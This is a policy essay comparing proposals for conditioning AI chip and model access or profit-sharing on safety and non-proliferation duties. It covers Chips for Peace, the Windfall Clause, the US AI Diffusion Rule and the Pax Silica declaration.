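O'Keefe lists five possible benefits. How much of each a defector could keep depends mainly on who holds the hardware and the weights.

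| Benefit | What a member keeps if it defects |
|---|---|
| Subsidised access to frontier models | Nothing, if the provider hosts them |
| Computing capacity reserved for running models | Nothing, if the chips are in a supplier's data centre; the chips, if they are in the member's own |
| Help adapting a model to local needs | The adapted model, if the member holds the weights; otherwise some know-how and its own data |
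| Training and other domestic capacity-building | Nearly everything |
| Cash | Everything already paid |

O'Keefe also wants the recipient states to be "in the driver's seat" when members choose the benefits. Recipients would have good reason to choose benefits they could keep after defecting, but suppliers would have as much reason to prefer hosted access. Cash might be a tolerable compromise because it does not directly spread dangerous technology, although a defector could spend it on smuggled chips.

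The JOLT Digest comment raises a related concern that less-developed states could exploit the technology without contributing anything in return or, at worst, use it against the suppliers. These risks are very different. If a government neglects its duties while its tax office uses a hosted model, the supplier loses some computing time, whereas a government that leaves with a copy of the weights can remove their safeguards and pass them on.

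### Model access for controls at home

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, by Michel Justen, describes a narrower trade, in which the United States would give allied states monitored access to private frontier models and they would act at home to prevent weaponised AI systems from spreading. Justen does not specify the exact measures. He thinks the arrangement would serve both American and allied interests, much as the Marshall Plan did when the United States helped Western Europe rebuild after the Second World War.

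The provider would have several ways to limit the access. It could:

- offer a model one to three generations behind its best
- offer a narrow model, for medicine or supply chains, in place of a general one
- train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filter its answers
- restrict how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once
- watch use in real time or only audit it occasionally

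Justen suggests these limits as ways to share AI without losing the American lead or spreading dangerous capabilities. They could also serve as the smaller penalties that Chips for Peace lacks. If the customs office still hadn't inspected anything after a warning, the country could get only the previous generation of models until it did. This would barely affect its hospitals, but it would affect the electricity company, which needs the newest model for its defences.

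Justen notes that a recipient must trust the provider more if the provider can revoke the benefit. Suppose a country spends $30 million to set up a testing institute and a customs unit, and the access is worth $15 million a year after running costs. The country recovers its $30 million only if the access lasts at least two years. Because the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users, a government may want some guarantee of continued access before it spends the money.

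Justen suggests building trust through small, reversible steps, outside oversight and penalties that both sides agree on in advance. More speculatively, he suggests escrow, in which each party leaves something valuable with a neutral holder and loses it by breaking the agreement. For example, the United States might deposit $30 million, which the other country would receive if it lost access without a proper finding against it.

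No such guarantee would be enough if the United States wanted a country to give up its own advanced AI programme. Justen thinks this might require "power-sharing", meaning benefits that significantly strengthen the recipient relative to the provider. His examples are frontier weights, offensive military technology and a veto over important decisions about AI. A provider can offer model access that it can suspend in return for customs checks, but a rival that gives up its programme will want benefits it can keep. The provider can't take back weights or weapons technology, so it has the least leverage in the deals where it asks for the most.

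Benefits on that scale could also tempt countries to speed up their AI programmes so that others would compensate them for stopping. And other states might refuse any deal if the leading country seemed close to AI so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences, a problem Justen leaves unsolved.

### Qualifying to buy chips

To import advanced chips in large quantities under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", a state would have to:

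- make a verifiable commitment to safe and secure chip practices
- bring its regulation of frontier AI into line with the safeguards of the proposed International AI Agency
- track the advanced chips on its territory
- obtain a finding that it complies

Suppliers could reassess a state that failed its assessment if it later complied. O'Keefe does not describe a way for an expelled member to rejoin. The agreement would not affect most electronics, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the chips it covers make up under 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

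Belfield would build the system on existing export controls. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. A record of every transfer would make the last known holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits would test the records. Later chips might contain hardware controls:

- A location check would time a chip's reply to a coded message, because a reply takes longer to arrive from farther away.
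- A networking limit would make it hard to link many chips into a cluster for frontier training.
- Remote enforcement would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed permission from an outside party.

Suppliers could sell chips with networking limits to a country that did not qualify for ordinary ones. Restricting a member to these chips would be another possible penalty short of expulsion. Remote enforcement would address O'Keefe's fear that a defector would keep its chips. But it would also let a foreign government shut off the computers that run a buyer's hospitals, so buyers would have the same worry as with hosted models. A determined government would try to disable these features.

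Until they exist, suppliers can only stop new deliveries. Belfield thinks this would still be effective, because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is soon out of date. That is true for a country that wants its companies to compete at the frontier. But old chips become more useful as training methods improve, so a state that defected could become more dangerous even as it fell behind the leaders. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a state that defected with 10,000 chips could, two years later, train a model that would have needed 80,000 chips when it left, provided it could learn or copy the new methods.

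### The entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive, offering those benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Its adversaries would become isolated and eventually find themselves better off if they stopped competing and took the same deal.

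Amodei compares this to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, under which inspectors could check whether a country had diverted uranium. But inspectors cannot measure support for a strategy to promote democracy, so the coalition would have to judge which countries were supportive enough. A country could keep its share through friendly speeches and votes while its AI companies ignored safety standards, or lose it over an unrelated quarrel despite having excellent safety laws.

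By June 2026, Amodei's proposals had moved closer to Chips for Peace. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), under the proposals independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold, and governments could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the international part as a coalition of the United States and its allies that would coordinate on managing AI risks, share critical supplies and tighten chip controls.

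The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the coalition as a bloc closed off from autocracies. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the original strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. The 2024 version presents a conflict for anyone joining for safety, because members need to scale quickly to stay ahead, but the rules in Chips for Peace would sometimes require them to hold a model back. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic would be among the coalition's main suppliers and export controls hamper its Chinese competitors.

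| Bargain | What a country receives | What it owes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Model access, training, cash and other aid; frontier chips | Safety regulation and non-proliferation measures, including export controls | Membership, and with it frontier hardware and software |
| Justen | Monitored use of private frontier models | Measures at home against the spread of weaponised AI | Some or all of its access |
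| Belfield | The right to import advanced chips | Frontier regulation that meets the agency's safeguards; chip tracking | New chips, until it complies again |
| Amodei (2024) | A share of the benefits of powerful AI | Support for the coalition's strategy | Presumably its share |

### Do the allies still control the chips?

All four bargains are worth more to a country that can't get the same things elsewhere. In 2024 O'Keefe wrote that more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value came from the United States and its democratic allies. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. He also warned that if China built an independent chip industry and didn't join Chips for Peace, the plan would be seriously weakened.

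Epoch AI compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia to gauge how close China is. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in Nvidia H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| The same for 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

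Huawei's output in 2026 is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 use foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

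Other evidence is more encouraging for China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in detail in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But Epoch AI says DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model on Huawei's chips, even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

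Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much China can do even while it is behind in AI computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the centre has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. Yet if its chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's usually do, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, large enough to attract extra scrutiny from governments, in about five weeks. Huawei's software is less mature, so the run would probably take longer, though not by enough to be reassuring. Engineers who took apart the more advanced of the centre's two Huawei chip models found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The allies therefore control the supply of essential components, but many of these components have reached Huawei anyway.

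An ordinary country considering the allies' terms would ask whether China could supply it instead. A national data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would take little more than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, so China could easily equip a few countries it especially wanted as friends, but it would struggle to equip a whole rival bloc. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecasts that China's own shortage will worsen as domestic demand grows.

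This may change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output in 2030, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. A country that only wanted to run good models in its hospitals and ministries might then not need the allies, though one that insisted on frontier performance still would.

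The allies could also lose their advantage by selling to China. CFR estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Any allied country that makes an essential part faces a similar temptation to sell.

### Who gave the suppliers the right to set the terms?

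Countries that don't make chips may object that the suppliers wrote the rules, judge compliance and keep the best technology for themselves. Belfield expects critics to say that his agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides states allowed a dangerous capability from states denied it. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large chip buyers, might resent losing access if their regulation of frontier AI fell short.

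Belfield replies that the suppliers already restrict chip exports. Current controls cut China off from advanced chips whatever it does, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access by proving that it met the safeguards. This is a good answer for countries that can't buy the chips now, but a weak one for countries that can, because the agreement would attach new conditions to their purchases and the suppliers would still set those conditions.

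O'Keefe would involve recipient countries from the beginning in choosing the benefits and designing the overall package. He also suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. These measures would make the bargain fairer, but the suppliers would still own the chip factories, and a recipient that lost a dispute would have nothing comparable to withhold. The procedures would therefore need to bind the suppliers even when that hurts their interests, for instance by stopping the United States from cutting off a member before independent judges had heard the case.

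CNAS warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build rival supply chains. It notes that even close allies have called for non-American AI computing. It recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners with less powerful compute. That would give partners more to lose by leaving, but it would keep the divide that critics object to.

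The JOLT Digest comment warns that excluded countries might become self-sufficient and form a rival coalition. It therefore recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they don't fully share the founders' values. Such countries would be valuable members because they could do the most damage from outside. But if countries are invited because they have promising chip industries, governments that want an invitation will have a reason to build chip factories. Once those factories are running, their countries will need the consortium's chips less.

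## Do schemes for sharing AI profits ask anything of the states they pay?

Chips for Peace would compensate countries for regulating AI and policing chip exports. Cullen O'Keefe proposed it four years after leading the design of a scheme that would spread AI profits around the world without requiring governments to do either. Like that earlier scheme, most later profit-sharing plans require companies or rich governments to pay, while the recipients promise little or nothing.

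### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. It defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would sign while such profits still looked unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time.

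The gift depends on profits before tax. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. The rates in the table are illustrative and come from O'Keefe and colleagues. The dollar amounts come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. The last column applies the rates to a company that earns $2 trillion in a year.

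| Profits as a share of world output | The same in 2026 dollars | Share the company gives away | Owed on profits of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1–1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | $147.4 billion |
| Over 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The company would owe about $159 billion, or 7.9% of its profits. Shared equally, that would be $19 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people, so a country of ten million would get about $190 million a year.

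The contract would have to specify how to measure world output. The IMF also publishes a figure of $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, profits of $2 trillion are less than 1% of world output, and the same company would owe only $18 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can make costly disputes unlikely, but the choice of measure alone changes the payment about ninefold.

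### How far away is a windfall?

AI developers earn far too little to reach even the 1% band. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion and its adjusted operating income, which leaves out several non-cash costs, at $1.62 billion. At that rate, it would have to earn 39 times as much to reach the band. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic lost $80 billion in the same six months, mostly because of a change in the value of its convertible notes. A contract that used the profits in published accounts could therefore require no payment from a company in a year when its business was doing well.

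The companies that sell chips to AI developers are much closer. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one firm, the oil company Saudi Aramco, with profits above 0.1% of world output. NVIDIA reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. At that pace it would earn $310 billion in a year, about 0.25% of world output. If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe roughly $1.8 billion a year. Its profits would still have to quadruple to count as a windfall, and grow more than sixfold to reach $2 trillion.

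One forum proposal, *The Intelligence Dividend*, would start substantial payments earlier, at 0.25% of world output, and raise the rate to 25% above 1% of world output. It would also immediately charge large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $3, a centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would pay about $2.6 million a year. The fee would do little to reduce world poverty, but it would get a fund running before anyone had to entrust it with $159 billion.

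### A contract that recipients don't sign

Recipient states have no obligations under the Windfall Clause because they are not parties to it. The clause is a contract between a company and a distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on. The suggested safeguards against abuse would restrain the people handing out the money, and include written reasons for major decisions, approval of each transaction by at least two people, and rewards for whistleblowers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether states should get equal shares or shares based on population, and whether poorer states should get more or be paid sooner.

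The country whose customs office never inspected a shipment could therefore collect its $190 million every year. A distributor could add a rule about chip smuggling, but the clause does not require one, and a body that specialises in giving money to poor people would be poorly equipped to investigate shipping records.

The clause might still discourage foreign governments from seizing a company's local assets. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government would be less tempted to do so if its own people stood to share in the profits, and that other countries would object if it did. That might protect the company, but it gives no one a way to get inspectors into a data centre.

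A windfall clause is intended to reduce inequality, but it might also change how companies behave. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the clause to a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. When no company has a clear lead, there is often a version of the clause that in theory guarantees full safety and raises every company's expected payoff. But the players in the model are companies, so the result gives no reason to expect a recipient government to enforce safety rules.

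### Global funds and bonds

Governments could also share profits through a fund of their own. Dennis and colleagues describe two versions. One is a multilateral fund that would collect contributions from AI developers and leading AI states, then make grants for development goals or for infrastructure that helps poorer countries use AI. It might look more legitimate than separate company schemes, and it would spare each donor the work of running its own.

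The second version adapts an idea called an AI Growth Bond. Through a fund, a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends out internationally. If AI companies did extremely well, perhaps by replacing large numbers of workers, the fund would grow as the need for it grew. Because it would own shares from the start, it would also avoid the long wait for a windfall.

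Dividends can be much smaller than earnings, though. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter and will pay a dividend of $0.25. At those rates, a fund that owned 1% of the company would get about $240 million a year in dividends, while its share of the earnings would be about $2.6 billion. To pay out more, the fund would have to sell shares, which would reduce its share of future earnings.

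Owning shares also gives governments an interest in the companies' success. Prospect warns that a US government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason not to regulate the companies aggressively. The same would apply to members of an international fund. Voting to hold back a dangerous model might reduce their dividends, so payments meant to win their support for safety rules could end up weakening it.

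UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much smaller fund, of $3 billion, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It would help developing countries build skills, data capacity and affordable computing power (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He put the cost at less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue (Patel, *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity*, 2026). The fund amounts to about 36 cents for each person in the world. It could pay for useful training and some shared computers, but few governments would change a law to keep their share.

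### What companies offered in 2026

Anthropic made the largest company commitment of the year on 18 October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, worth $105 billion.

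Anthropic's fund is more tangible than a promise about profits that may never come, but the Windfall Clause would be more binding. Payments under the clause would rise automatically, while Anthropic's board can decide against adding to the 5%. The clause would also give an outside distributor a contract to enforce; Anthropic will own its fund outright. The company says it chose this structure for the flexibility to give to traditional charities or pay "specific populations" directly.

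Nobody outside the company yet knows which populations those might be. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not settled how their wealth-sharing proposals would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's pledge but found it hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract."

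Other proposals would keep the money in the United States. According to Prospect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving 5% of his company to an American sovereign wealth fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. The proposed *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax AI companies with at least $200 million in related annual receipts by taking half of their equity for a fund under the US Treasury. Both proposals would compete with plans to share profits with other countries. A company that has just given up half its equity to the Treasury, for example, will be less willing to give more to other states.

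### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025, comes closest to joining payments to duties. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". They build it on three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
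- technology transfer and capacity-building
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities

The third pillar covers non-proliferation, which the Windfall Clause leaves out. But as with an agency that both promotes and controls AI, combining the two aims doesn't make the payments conditional on non-proliferation.

The framework also outlines prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states, broadly the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Readiness is different from good conduct. A country that has kept all its promises may still lack the reliable power a large data centre needs, and a rich country with excellent engineers may smuggle chips. A readiness test can stop a fund from buying equipment nobody can run, but using it as a penalty would hurt the poorest countries most.

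### Should the money come with conditions?

One argument for paying states without conditions is that the money compensates people for harm done by AI. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI could leave many people unable to find work through no fault of their own, and that it could close off a common route to growth for poorer countries, making goods with cheap labour. On this view, a garment worker who loses her job to a machine has the same claim whether or not her government lets inspectors into its data centres.

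Need is another reason to keep the conditions simple. An extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Dennis and colleagues report that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that, on current trends, 590 million still will in 2030. Many of them live under weak governments, which would find it hardest to meet complicated conditions. A fund that required well-run customs offices might send most of its money to countries that needed it less.

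Who would set the conditions also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues think that everyone should have some voice in how a distributor spends a windfall, perhaps through elections or international organisations. People already object when outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside a country. They would have more reason to object if the outsiders were a company's board, or the government of the country where the company had made its profits.

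However, the money could buy a great deal of compliance. In the earlier example of three states and a dangerous buyer, policing its own traders cost each state $6 million a year. If a distributor withheld a tenth of a country's $190 million until its customs office policed traders, the country would lose $19 million by failing to do so. Giving up that leverage seems wasteful if the result is a leak that harms everyone, including the people the fund is meant to help.

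Windfall payments would arrive only after a company has built extremely profitable AI, but governments need to stop smuggling and protect model weights well before then. The promise of later payments could still influence governments now if each government's share depended on its record in the meantime. Forethought's plan for an AGI project works a little like this, because only countries in good standing would share the profits. But a finance minister who faces an election next year may not care much about profits that might arrive in 2040.

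A more ordinary worry is that a government might steal the money or spend it on weapons. Auditors can check whether it built the clinics it promised, and few people would call that condition unfair. But a government that receives $190 million for clinics can take $190 million of its own out of the health budget and buy chips with it, and an audit of the clinics would not reveal this.

Paying individuals directly makes this harder, but it also separates compensating people from influencing their governments. A fund could send everyone a basic sum whatever their government did, and pay governments a further amount only while they enforced safety rules. The garment worker would keep her compensation, and her government would still lose money if it stopped enforcing the rules. Somebody would have to decide how to divide the money, and each government would presumably argue for more of it to come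 without conditions.

### Stopping the next payment

A fund can stop future payments by deciding not to send them, but money that a government has already spent on salaries or roads is very hard to recover. Courts in one country are usually reluctant to seize another government's property, and a fund that tried to recover the money would probably spend years in litigation.

A state that breaks its promises can therefore lose only what it still expects to receive. Suppose the country of ten million gets its $190 million a year in quarterly instalments, and the fund discovers a breach after two years. The country keeps the $380 million it has received, and the fund can withhold the next instalment of $47.5 million. If the fund had paid ten years' money in advance, it would have nothing to withhold until the eleventh year. Similarly, the fund can suspend dividends if it holds the shares and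 passes the dividends on, but a country that owns the shares can sell them.

Small, frequent payments make it easier to enforce conditions, but they give the recipient less security. A government can't responsibly commit to long-term spending, such as nurses' salaries, with money that may stop next quarter.

The Windfall Clause would make this worse, because the payments would change abruptly around the 1% threshold. If the company's profits fell 40%, from $2 trillion to $1.2 trillion, its bill would fall 93%, from $159 billion to under $11 billion. The country's share would drop from $190 million to about $13 million even though the country had done nothing wrong, and whoever was relying on the money to keep it compliant would lose most of their influence.

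### Could the payer refuse?

The easiest way for a company to refuse is never to sign. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets directors give reasonable amounts to charity, and its courts have treated 10% of taxable income as a helpful guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the Windfall Clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. A 1% chance of owing $159 billion has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, or less after discounting for the delay, while a 50% chance has an expected cost of almost $80 billion. The argument is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to earn a windfall, which also have the most to lose by signing.

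A company that had signed would find it harder to escape paying. The 1% band is there partly for legal reasons, since a company that has made small payments for years can't easily claim that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues would also count the profits of affiliated companies together, so that a signatory couldn't hide its earnings in a subsidiary. It could still hold profits down by spending more on data centres, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that spending was a sensible investment or an excuse to avoid paying.

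OpenAI at first voluntarily capped returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted, it was reportedly planning to move away from that model to attract investment. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. This allows directors to be generous but does not oblige them to pay any particular country.

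Even if the company wanted to pay, its home state could tax the windfall first, forbid transfers to countries it disliked, or take over the company. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users immediately, so it might well stop a payment to a foreign treasury too. If the US Treasury owned half of every large AI company, it would also bear half the cost of each payment abroad. Voters might question that expense, and the recipients could not vote in US elections.

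Recipient countries could avoid some of this dependence by taxing the companies directly. They often can't, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026), because tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Dozens of governments are negotiating a UN treaty that could change this. A country that taxed AI profits earned from its own citizens would have revenue that no donor could suspend, though the company could still threaten to leave. A consortium would then have less to offer that country in exchange for inspections.

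## What conditions do governments attach to AI access in practice?

Since January 2025, the United States has been deciding who may buy advanced chips and use the newest models. Its decisions are the best evidence so far of whether governments make access conditional on a duty. No windfall fund has yet had to decide whether to keep paying a government that ignores chip smuggling.

Access that depends on performing a duty is easy to confuse with access that depends on political alignment, because friendly countries often do what Washington wants anyway. For example, a neutral country with excellent customs officers, secure data centres and cool relations with the United States might apply alongside an ally that votes with Washington but has never inspected a shipment. The neutral country should get more access if the condition is performing a duty, while the ally should get more if the condition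 is political alignment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of some of the most capable closed models, and divided countries into three groups. The country counts in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, and the limits come from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

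| Group | Examples | What buyers there could get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea | Chips and model weights without a licence |
| About 120 other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | The equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, and more on certain conditions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia | No advanced chips |

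A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Its government had to sign an agreement with the United States to double the national limit to 100,000. The rule's designers hoped the prospect of more chips would lead governments to adopt American technology standards and protections.

Data-centre companies could apply for a trusted status that gave them a separate allotment, which did not count against the country's. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies from anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries were eligible. They had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American security standard for cloud services, satisfy further requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and AI-specific cybersecurity, and report regularly.

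The biggest American cloud companies could get a broader version of this status, with limits on where they put their chips. A company that owned a million H100s, for example, had to keep more than half of them in the United States, and could put no more than 250,000 across the middle group and 70,000 in any one country there. A middle-group country could therefore host more chips belonging to a single American company than it could buy under the basic limit.

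Under the company route, an operator in a middle-group country could qualify for more chips by hiring guards, vetting engineers and filing reports, and an auditor could check whether it had done so. But the country's government could at best double the national limit, while countries in the top group had no limit even if they were careless. The rule also didn't describe any way for a country to move from the middle group to the top one. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all outside the top group, although the Carnegie Endowment thought they presented low risks of smuggling and misuse at the time.

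The grouping reflected more than friendship. Japan, for instance, was already providing valuable help in keeping chip-making equipment from China before the rule existed. A government that shares intelligence with Washington is also easier to check than one that doesn't. Alignment can be a reasonable substitute for inspection when inspection is slow or expensive, but it works badly for a country like Switzerland, and it gives an ally already in the top group no reason to improve.

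For most of the middle group, the conditions would hardly have mattered. If a country of ten million people had one mid-sized data centre with 5,000 chips, it could build nine more before reaching the limit of 50,000, so its government had little reason to negotiate an agreement or fix its customs office. India was likely to reach the limit quickly. Smugglers could get around the rule by setting up shell companies and ordering 1,700 chips through each without a licence. Thirty shell companies could buy 51,000 chips in a year, more than the national allotment for three years. The Carnegie article therefore recommended cutting the licence-free amount to about 300.

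It also recommended telling governments that they could be promoted to the top group, without specifying exactly which reforms would earn promotion, so that Washington kept its bargaining power. That might get a better deal from a country with a lot to offer. But a government can't pass a law to meet an unstated standard, and if it passes one and still isn't promoted, it may reasonably conclude that the law was never what Washington wanted.

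Case-by-case bargaining is also slow. The Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and never reached the wider agreement it wanted with that country's government. Dozens of such negotiations would have overwhelmed the officials responsible for them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Nobody therefore found out how well the rule worked, and an operator that had spent four months tightening its security to gain trusted status got nothing for it from the American government.

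### What Pax Silica's members promise

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring together countries that supply the minerals, energy, chips and data centres behind AI. Its members commit to much less than they would under the allied chip bargain in Chips for Peace, which sounds similar and includes some of the same countries.

Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, fills less than two pages. The signatories say that they want to:

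- reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers
- respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping
- make foreign investment more secure
- cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology
- build trusted data centres, cables and networks

In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology behind the AI economy. That stack runs from minerals to frontier models, so the offer is in principle wider than hosted access or a chip quota. But the commitment is only to try, so a government could fail to provide access without breaking it. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, identify who would decide which countries qualify, or state that signing is enough.

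The text contains no inspections, reporting requirements, voting rule or penalties. Its verbs are all mild ("recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor"). The question of who judges whether a member has met its commitments therefore doesn't arise, and even a careless ally could be in full compliance as soon as it signed.

An earlier version, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* in December 2025, went a little further. Its signatories sought to build "only" trusted networks, free from control by countries or entities "of concern". A country with equipment from a Chinese state-controlled company in its phone network would have fallen short of that aim. The later text, which Lithuania's government has put online, omits the word "only" and the reference to countries of concern, so the same country could sign it comfortably.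 The softer wording may have helped attract more signatories.

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories at the start to 25 by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* by ITIF, an American technology think tank. The first seven were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May (The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Ten more signed in the week of the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, including the European Union, for which the European Commission signed (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

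Not everyone counts the same way. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

The Office of the Government of Lithuania's memo of 28 August 2026, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis*, recommends that ministers consider joining both Pax Silica and a separate minerals agreement with the United States. It lists the expected benefits as closer strategic cooperation with Washington, more foreign investment, lower risks for business and a better chance for Lithuania's laser industry to join chip supply chains. It mentions no law that Lithuania would have to change, no check it would have to pass and no access to a particular model. Lithuania would be joining mainly for closer ties with the United States, which is a sensible aim for a small country bordering Russia.

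### What members have received

Pax Silica has yet to deliver its main benefits. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Split equally among 25 signatories, that would be $10 million each. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

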